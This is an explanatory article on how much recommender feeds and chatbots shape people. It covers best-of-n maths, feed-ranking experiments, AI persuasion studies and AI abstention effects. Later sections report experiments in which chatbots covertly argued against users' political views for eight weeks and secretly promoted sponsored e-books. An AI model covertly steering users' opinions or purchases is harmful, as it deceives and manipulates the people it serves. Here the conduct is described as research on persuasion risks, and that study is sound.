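Recommenders and language models can both work by scoring several options and keeping the best. With language models, engineers call this best-of-n sampling: the model writes n replies to the same message, a scoring program rates them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A widely used formula gives the effect on the distribution of replies:

shift = ln n − (n − 1)/n

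The shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the winning replies, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each one. The formula uses natural logarithms, so dividing the result by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits.

To derive the formula, let u be the percentile, between 0 and 1, of a reply's score among everything the model might write. A single random reply is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its density is 1. All n replies fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the percentile of the highest-scoring reply has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The shift is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over highest-scoring replies, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the shift is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

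For n = 1,500, the shift is 7.31 − 1.00 = 6.31 nats, or 9.1 bits. This is about 1.4 bits less than log₂ 1,500, because the best of 1,500 random draws is in the top 1 in 1,500 only 63% of the time. If the model instead kept writing until a reply reached the top 1 in 1,500, it would need 1,500 attempts on average, and the shift would be the full 10.6 bits.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the shift, although many papers had claimed it was exact. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, a shift of 1 bit, however many samples the model draws. For 1,500 samples the formula gives 9.1 bits.

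The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to come up twice among the n samples. If no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ in natural-log units. Long, open-ended replies usually meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. In tests with Google's Gemma model, Beirami and colleagues found that for questions such as "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already substantially inaccurate at about 20 samples.

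They also proved that the best of n replies can beat a single random reply at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the same scoring program.

| Samples | log₂ n | Largest shift, in bits | Largest share of wins against one random reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 66.7% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 99.0% |
| 1,500 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 99.93% |

Going from 100 samples to 1,500 adds almost 4 bits but raises the share of wins by less than a percentage point. The extra bits could still matter if the best reply is far better than a good one, a difference that neither column measures.

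The figure for a feed is 9.1 or 10.6 bits, depending on the comparison. X's software scores each of its 1,500 candidates once, with no repeat draws, and puts the top-scoring one first. Compared with a random pick from the same 1,500, that is a shift of 10.6 bits. The 9.1 bits would describe a system that took 1,500 posts at random from a much larger pool and showed the best. With a pool of 500 million equally likely posts, the formula for that figure would be accurate to about a hundredth of a bit. X does not choose its candidates at random, so its top post represents a shift of more than 9.1 bits compared with a random post from the whole pool.

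A chatbot that writes only one reply has n = 1, so the formula gives zero. Some selection may already have happened during training. Meta, for example, used best-of-n replies to train its Llama 2 model further, so the finished model tends to write such replies at the first attempt. Ana's one reply can correctly be counted as 0 bits of selection, 240 bits of variation or a ceiling of 4,980 bits.

### Uses and limits of the counts

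Decision counts are most useful to whoever pays for the computers. In 2023, one run of Twitter's recommendation process took 220 seconds of processor time, split across many machines so that the user waited less than 1.5 seconds. At 5 billion runs a day, this would keep about 12.7 million processor cores busy around the clock. Scoring twice as many candidates would have roughly doubled the cost of the scoring stage, even if users noticed no difference in their feeds.

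The computing load of feeds and chatbots depends on the size of the models as well as the number of decisions. As a rule of thumb, a neural network performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each item or token. Twitter's 48-million-parameter ranking network would have needed about 144 billion operations to rank 1,500 candidates. A hypothetical chatbot that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need 60 trillion for a 300-token reply, roughly 400 times as many. The comparison leaves out the work of finding the candidates, and X's newer model probably needs far more computation than the old one.

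Bits can measure how much room a system has for personalization. It takes 33 bits to give each of 8 billion people a different label. Four ordered slots filled from the same 1,500 candidates provide 42 bits, so in principle everyone on Earth could get a different top four. But a platform that showed everyone the ten most popular posts would still be picking ten from 1,500, and its feed would not be personalized. Measuring actual personalization therefore requires data on how much feeds differ between people.

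Neither the counts nor the bits show which system makes more important decisions. If all 1,500 candidates were clips of the same goal, choosing one would still take 10.6 bits, even though Ana's evening would be much the same whichever clip came first. By contrast, deciding whether to sign the lease took at most 1 bit because there were only two options.

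## Experiments that change how a feed is ranked

Researchers can measure the effects of ranking most directly by giving randomly chosen people a differently ranked feed and comparing them with people who keep the ordinary one. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference beyond chance comes from the feed. In these experiments, ranking has had clear effects on how long people use an app and much smaller effects on their opinions.

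### Time attributable to ranking

The usual alternative to a ranked feed is a chronological one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects public evidence on how usage changed when platforms switched some users to a chronological feed.

| Platform | Length of the test | Change with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, reported in 2018 | 10 days | Time down 3%, and still falling at the end |
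| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time down 20% |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time down 10% |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Years | Posts seen per day down about 38% |

The two Facebook results suggest that a short test misses most of the drop in use, presumably because it takes people weeks to find the app duller and open it less often. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that use stayed lower for months or years.

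A 20% drop means ranking accounted for 20 of every 100 minutes people had been spending on Facebook. The midpoint of the Facebook and Instagram figures is 15%, the middle value used in the earlier estimate of 1.5 billion hours a day that people would not otherwise have spent. Ana's hypothetical drop from 40 minutes to 25 would be 37.5%, nearly twice the drop on Facebook. Twitter's 38% is a drop in posts seen, and people who see fewer posts may spend longer on each, so their time may have fallen by less.

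The chronological feeds in these tests usually kept some quality filters and rules for variety, and the ordinary feeds used many signals besides predicted engagement. The percentages therefore measure how much a company's whole ranking system adds over a fairly simple rule, not over no ranking.

### The 2020 election study

The 2020 figures come from an experiment that Guess and colleagues ran in cooperation with Meta and published in *Science* in 2023. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, a random group of consenting users got a chronological feed while the others kept the usual ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook, and a separate sample on Instagram.

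The chronological feed cut hateful and intolerant content almost in half, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. But the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. People also saw more political content and fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Despite these changes, the surveys showed no detectable effect on polarization or most other political attitudes.

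In an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, Guess suggested some reasons why attitudes changed little. Three months is short for people who may have used Facebook for over a decade. Political news made up only about 6% of the feed, and people also hear about politics from television, podcasts and colleagues. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* adds that survey measures of stable attitudes rarely change after short-term changes to a product. The result is therefore good evidence that three months of chronological order changes such attitudes little, but weak evidence about the effects that years of ranking had already had.

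Two related experiments from the same collaboration also found little effect on attitudes. One reduced posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third for three months, and none of eight attitude measures changed detectably. The other removed reshared posts, and people spent less time on Facebook. They also knew less about the week's news, because reshares supply most of the political news in the feed.

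Meta also changed its ranking while the 2020 study was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 emergency changes meant to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. So the people who kept the "usual" feed did not have Facebook's normal one for the whole study. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time.

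A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological share is set at 100, the ranked share is 59. Suppose the emergency changes had lowered the ranked share by 24%. Without them it would have been

59 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78

and the gap would have been 22%, about half the published figure. This probably corrects too much, because the period Bagchi and colleagues identified began on November 3 and overlapped with only the last 50 or so of the study's 90 days. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted every post by users with two or more reports against them.

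Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. This general caution is fair, but it does not tell readers that the system changed partway through. The critics continued the argument with González-Bailón and Lazer, who led another paper from the collaboration. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, the critics object that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, and that relying on Meta's own classifiers makes the findings hard to replicate.

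The dispute is mainly about misinformation, but it also affects how to interpret the results on attitudes. If the emergency ranking was less divisive than Facebook's normal one, the study compared two fairly mild feeds and could have missed an effect of the normal ranking.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Moving people off an algorithmic feed can also have different effects from moving them onto one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both directions in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. They paid active American users to stay on either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before the study, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned about half of each group to switch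 to the other feed.

The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the same feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
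| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it on or off did not affect which party people identified with or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other.

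Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations than the chronological feed did. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who stayed on the chronological setting.

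Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use therefore still follows a list of accounts that the algorithm helped build. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes on Facebook, since the chronological feeds in that study drew on friends, pages and groups that people had added while using a ranked feed.

The evidence on switching the algorithm on is much weaker than the evidence on switching it off. It comes from 1,206 people who had all chosen a chronological feed, and the estimates are imprecise. For the question about Trump, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm than other users do. Adjusting for age, education and other known characteristics did not change the findings, but no adjustment was possible for unmeasured traits, such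 as a desire for control.

The effects appear to come mostly from Republicans and independents, and they apply to X in 2023, before the company replaced its ranking model.

### Moving particular kinds of posts

Other researchers kept the platform's algorithm and changed the position of certain posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a browser extension that intercepts a user's X feed and reorders it within about three seconds. A language model checks each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and the extension moves posts that express at least four. *Science* published the study in 2025.

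The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes to feeds in the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. In one part, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants, who saw 91% fewer of them than a control group with X's normal ranking. In the other part, it added hostile posts for some participants, who saw 23% more of them than their own control group.

Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. Both results are only just significant, and the interval for the first is 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling, but this effect had disappeared in a survey taken a day after the experiment ended. That survey was too early to show how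 long the warmer feelings lasted.

The interventions had no measurable effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Most participants (74%) said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience on X. This makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X together for six months around the 2024 election. They compared each platform's default ranking with five alternatives, three of them chosen through a competition. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and a second did the same but also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and a fourth recommended posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties.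 The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, answered a survey and entered the analysis. Across all five alternatives, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. A broader index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues equate the 1.5 degrees with about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States, which implies a rise of only about 0.6 degrees a year.

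The alternative rankings barely changed how long people spent on the platforms. Average use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If X had already been maximizing time spent, other rankings should have reduced it. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes. The experiment found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

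The new rankings' effect on polarization is probably real but small. It was significant at the 5% level, but polarization was one of ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the ten outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one looked significant. However, all five alternative rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and two did so significantly by themselves. The size of the effect also fits earlier work, including a study in which Levy asked Facebook users to follow news outlets with opposing views and found a change of about 1 degree.

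Detecting effects this small requires very large experiments. With two equal groups and one survey, a common rule of thumb is that the number of people needed in each group is 16 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.10 requires about 1,600 people per group, and an effect of 0.03 requires about 18,000. Surveying the same people repeatedly reduces these numbers.

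A referee raised this problem when reviewing the plan for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), an experiment by William Brady and colleagues on the social network Bluesky. They planned to divide 1,600 people among three feeds, enough to detect an effect of 0.10. The referee noted that field studies of algorithms typically find much smaller effects on attitudes, and that one of the larger estimates was 0.03 to 0.06.

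Effects on the content of a feed are much easier to detect. The engagement-based feed in Brady's experiment amplified hostile and moralizing political posts during the eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University (2026). A redesigned feed reduced this without making people enjoy the platform less. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) also found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other side, compared with a chronological feed.

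### Small effects and large audiences

A change too small to notice in any one person can still add up across a large audience. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook put a reminder to vote at the top of the feeds of nearly all the 61 million American adults in an experiment. Most also saw pictures of friends who had clicked "I Voted", while about 1% of the users got no reminder. Bond and colleagues compared the groups using public voting records and published the results in 2012. They estimated that the reminder directly produced about 60,000 extra votes, or roughly one for every thousand people who saw it:

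61 million people × 0.001 ≈ 61,000 votes

The researchers attributed another 280,000 votes to the reminder's influence on the friends of people who saw it. That brings the total to 340,000, or 5.6 votes per thousand recipients. More than four fifths of the total depends on influence between friends, which is harder to measure than the direct effect.

Multiplying by a large audience also multiplies any error in the estimated effect. If the direct effect were 0.5 or 1.5 votes per thousand people instead of 1, the direct total would be about 30,000 or 90,000 votes, respectively. Extra votes also don't necessarily change who wins, because the margin stays the same if the additional voters split evenly between the parties.

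Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). Reminders usually have less effect in presidential elections because many campaigns are already urging people to vote.

Projections for future elections depend heavily on the assumed effect per person. In a laboratory study, *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, repeated reminders raised people's stated intention to vote by 14.9%. The study projects 2 to 3 million extra voters in an American national election if a platform used by 60% to 70% of 154 million voters sent such reminders. That is 20 to 30 extra voters for every thousand of the roughly 100 million users. At the direct effect per person from 2010, the same audience would produce only about 100,000 extra votes, or 560,000 counting the influence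 on friends. Repeated reminders may work better than a single one, but people often say they will vote and then don't.

The 2010 experiment added a message to the feed and did not test ranking. In an experiment that Kramer and colleagues published in 2014, Facebook left some positive or negative posts out of the feeds of about 690,000 users for one week. *Emotional Contagion in the Online Depression Community* recounts that people who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive posts and more negative ones. The effect was tiny, about one fewer positive word per thousand words written.

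If 100 million people each wrote 100 words a day, that difference would remove 10 million positive words a day. This total is much harder to interpret than 340,000 votes, because each extra vote counts the same, while a slight shift in the wording of millions of posts might not make anyone noticeably sadder. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, raised the ethical concern that such experiments manipulate content on a massive scale with unknown consequences for the people involved. They studied a week of ordinary Twitter activity instead.

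Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings reduced Facebook use by only 0.37 minutes per person per day, but the same reduction across the 2.11 billion daily users Facebook last reported would total 13 million person-hours a day. The real figure could be quite different, because the participants were Americans using computers, while most Facebook users are not American and do not use it on a computer.

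### Creators, whole networks and long-term effects

Most of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's the same, so the people who write the posts had no reason to write differently. A politician whose insults reach a few hundred fewer people probably won't notice. If the platform ranked insults lower for everyone, politicians who relied on them would lose much of their audience and might change what they write.

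Stray and colleagues expect such changes by creators to reduce polarization further. But the effect could shrink if creators learned to imitate the signs of compassion that a classifier rewards without becoming less hostile. The platforms' long-term tests of chronological feeds do not show which would happen, because they too measured effects only on viewers.

A person with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through ranked feeds and shared. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a simulation to estimate what would happen if everyone switched to one. In the model, a user can see an influential account's posts in a given month if they retweeted that account the month before. The simulated switch reduced engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but engagement rose in about a third of the months.

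A chronological feed may therefore help or hurt engagement depending on what people are posting about at the time, so an experiment that covers a single month could produce an unusual result. The simulation is also limited because real users follow many accounts they never retweet.

Some effects reverse over time. Facebook once removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. A one-month test would have shown the opposite of the longer-term effect at Facebook, and might well have done so at YouTube.

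The six months of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are probably long enough for people's habits to settle, since users typically take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. None of the experiments on attitudes lasted long enough to show how a decade of ranking affects someone's friendships or politics. The group that Twitter kept on a chronological feed from 2016 came closest to a long-term comparison, but the results that Cunningham and colleagues cite for it cover the posts people saw, not their opinions.

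## Experiments with chatbots: persuasion and abstention

Experiments with chatbots are usually much shorter than experiments with feeds. In a typical one, people state their opinion on a policy, talk to a chatbot about it for around ten minutes and state their opinion again. These conversations change opinions far more than months of altered feed ranking do. But when researchers had a chatbot argue with people during eight weeks of everyday use, opinions hardly changed.

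### Ten minutes of open argument

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the model then argued for that position. The conversations averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes. Afterward, people's agreement averaged 9.4 points higher than that of a control group that had no such conversation.

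Much of the effect doesn't require a conversation. Some participants read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of talking with it. Conversation was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive, which implies an effect of about 7.2 points for the message and 10.1 for the conversation. Most people can read 200 words in about a minute, so the conversation took about eight minutes longer and added only about 3 points.

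The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with facts. Instructing them to do so raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Picking the most persuasive of 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn (best-of-n sampling) added 2.3 points for open-source models but only 0.6 for the leading commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' candidate replies were more alike.

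Voters' views of presidential candidates are probably harder to change than their views on a policy they have rarely thought about. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged about 10 points, according to the website Brewminate.

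In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 19 professional canvassers and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. In conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, the chatbots moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for randomly chosen people.

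The chatbots' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the chatbots to human length and pace, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the chatbots did no better than debaters who had trained against them. A chatbot can therefore present several times as much argument in an hour as a person can.

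In a separate experiment, 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional canvasser or, in the control group, with a chatbot about something unrelated. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. The median appeal lasted 10 minutes. Compared with the control group, Claude raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

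The threefold ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be from about 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the two effects is more certain, at 11 to 18 pence. The stakes were very low, though, and people may be less careful with money they received a few minutes earlier than with money they already had.

Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act can also require different methods. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found sizable effects on behavior such as signing petitions. But effects on opinions did not reliably predict effects on actions, and conversations dense with information, which work best on opinions, worked less well on actions.

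### How quickly the effects fade

In the 2025 study of 707 issues, people who had talked with GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of the original shift a month later. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the shift remained after more than a month.

The 2026 comparison with human persuaders has the longest follow-up. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, a median of ten months after their conversations. The chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to detect. If the shift in opinion shrank by 60% every month, almost none of it would remain after ten months. Most of the fading therefore probably happens early, and a small part of the change lasts.

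When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked with Claude no longer donated measurably more than the control group.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in these studies were paid to discuss a subject that someone else had chosen. In the election experiments, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. People who use a chatbot at home choose their own subjects and rarely debate policy.

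Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions much closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- an unmodified chatbot
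- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one conversation that openly tried to change the person's mind

Suppose the policy is a higher minimum wage and Ana supports it. The covert chatbot would help her with her lease as usual and argue against the policy only if she asked about something related. If she asked why her favorite café had raised its prices, for example, it might bring up the cost of wages and say that such laws can hurt the workers they are meant to help.

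The covert chatbot had moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The experiment shows that weeks with a persuasive chatbot can change people's views less than a single conversation does. If people used the covert chatbot for 7 minutes a day, the average for ChatGPT's users worldwide, they spent about 6.5 hours with it in eight weeks. That is roughly 40 times as long as a ten-minute conversation, but the effect was about a tenth as large. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of exposure time, because the two kinds of persuasion also differed in how open they were and in how often the policy came up.

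The small effect may really be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, but by the rule of thumb used earlier for feed experiments, reliably detecting an effect of 0.034 would take nearly 14,000 per group. Comparing two groups of 1,050 gives a margin of error of about 0.09, or less after adjusting for people's earlier views. So the true effect could be as large as 0.12, a third of the effect of the open conversation.

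### Why the covert chatbot had so little effect

To be persuaded, a person has to receive an argument and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to chatbots. An open conversation in a study ensures by design that the participant receives the argument, but in everyday use this first step may fail most of the time.

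If only one participant in ten ever raised the policy, and the covert arguments worked as well on them as an open conversation would have, the average effect across all participants would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Velez and colleagues found. If everyone raised it often, the arguments must have been very weak. Both explanations count against using hours as a measure of influence, but they have different implications for a chatbot that can steer the conversation toward its subject.

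Hiding its aim probably did not make the covert chatbot ineffective and, if anything, should have helped it. In experiments on conspiracy beliefs, *Just the Facts* (2026) found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, found that disclosing persuasive intent made a chatbot less persuasive.

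Fading could explain part of the gap, since some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the end. But if 40% of an effect remains after a month, the open conversation's effect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, which is still four times the covert effect.

Hidden persuasion can work well when the user is already making the decision in question. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. Without telling participants, the researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted those books in various ways. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the uptake of sponsored books. The conversations were all about choosing a book, and few people have a firm view on which of several unfamiliar books to take.

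Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is convincing for general-purpose assistants, whose users choose the subject, but less so for chatbots that contact people first. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), although voters can ignore those messages too.

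### Giving up AI assistants for two weeks

Persuasion experiments test for a change in one opinion, while taking chatbots away can reveal effects that nobody designed the chatbots to have. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on it and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 people to abstain for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices.

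Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 among the 442 who answered a follow-up survey. The fourteen-day group also reported seeing more people in person.

Time spent socializing rose on average by 0.13 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The gap did widen significantly over the two weeks. Giving up AI had no detectable effect on mood, general well-being or hours worked.

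Few participants had used ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI assistants displace the small exchanges that come with asking another person for help. In 7.7% of written answers, people in the fourteen-day group described asking others for something they would have asked an AI, such as recipes from family members. They mentioned more free time or fewer distractions in another 9.2% of answers, and little or no change in their social lives in 42.3%.

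There are several reasons for caution. Participants knew they were abstaining and rated their own loneliness, so some may have reported the benefit they expected. The one-day group was meant to reduce this problem, but people who abstain for one day are reminded of it much less than people who abstain for fourteen. Dropout was also uneven, since 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey and 74% of the one-day group did. The researchers chose the sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and when a study that size finds a significant effect of 0.10, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. However, about a fifth of the people who finished in the fourteen-day group did not abstain fully, which would make the measured effect smaller.

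The effect on loneliness, relative to the one-day group, was no larger for heavy users than for people who had been using AI for 15 minutes a day. People with older accounts did benefit more. Participants estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates could hide a real relationship. Still, if each hour with a chatbot added a fixed amount of loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained the most from stopping.

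### Effect per hour

Dividing an effect by the time it took puts chatbots and feeds in the same unit, at least on paper. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, nine minutes of conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points:

9.4 points ÷ 9 minutes × 60 ≈ 63 points per hour

Among the feed studies, Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X is a convenient match because it also used a 100-point scale. Seven days with fewer hostile posts made people 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party. If they spent half an hour a day on X, the rate is:

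2.1 degrees ÷ (7 days × 0.5 hours) = 0.6 degrees per hour

By this measure, the chatbot is about 100 times as powerful as the change to the feed. The ratio would be about 35 if users spent 10 minutes a day on X, and about 210 if they spent an hour.

The calculation wrongly assumes that effects grow in proportion to time. At 63 points per hour, a two-hour conversation would move people by 126 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The rate for the 200-word message would be more than 400 points per hour, because people read it so quickly. In the conspiracy experiments, telling the AI to be concise cut the length of its replies by about half without detectably weakening their effect.

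The rate also depends on when researchers measure the effect. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the chatbots' effect works out to 55 points per hour right after the conversation and about 8 points per hour ten months later. Piccardi and colleagues have no comparable later figure for the feed.

Even with perfect timing, the two studies would measure different things, since one degree of warmth toward a political party is not equivalent to one point of agreement with a policy. The chatbot's users were paid to read arguments on a single subject, while X's users scrolled as usual and mostly saw content unrelated to the hostile posts that the extension moved. For one part of the 2025 study, the researchers chose policies with moderate public support so that opinions had room to change, whereas feelings about a party have usually had years to settle.

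The comparison groups also differ. The chatbot's 9.4 points are the difference between a persuasive conversation and none, while the feed's 2.1 degrees separate two versions of a feed, both full of political posts. A feed experiment that matched the chatbot study would involve paying people to spend nine minutes reading posts that argue for one policy, and might well find a large effect.

The covert chatbot makes a fairer comparison, because Velez and colleagues changed one feature of a product that people then used as they liked for weeks. Stray and colleagues made a similar change to feeds, and their alternative rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations over six months. The covert chatbot's effect was 0.034 over eight weeks. The estimates are too imprecise to show which effect is larger, and they measure different outcomes. But the hundredfold gap disappears, which suggests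 that it came mostly from paying people for their attention.

Some changes to feeds have had larger effects. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift of 0.12 standard deviations after switching on X's algorithm, which is three to four times the covert chatbot's effect, although the margins of error overlap.

### Opinions and decisions in ordinary chats

Most everyday conversations with chatbots do not involve an attempt to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models instructed to argue for a side with models that answered as usual. The instructed models changed people's political views, but the others had no detectable effect. The estimate for the others was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

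Zhao and colleagues cite research in which 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, which would be about 84 million of the estimated 4.4 billion messages a day. Practical guidance made up 28.8%, or nearly 1.3 billion messages a day. This category would probably include Ana's question about her lease as well as questions about exercise plans and stain removal, so its size is weak evidence of how many messages lead to an important decision.

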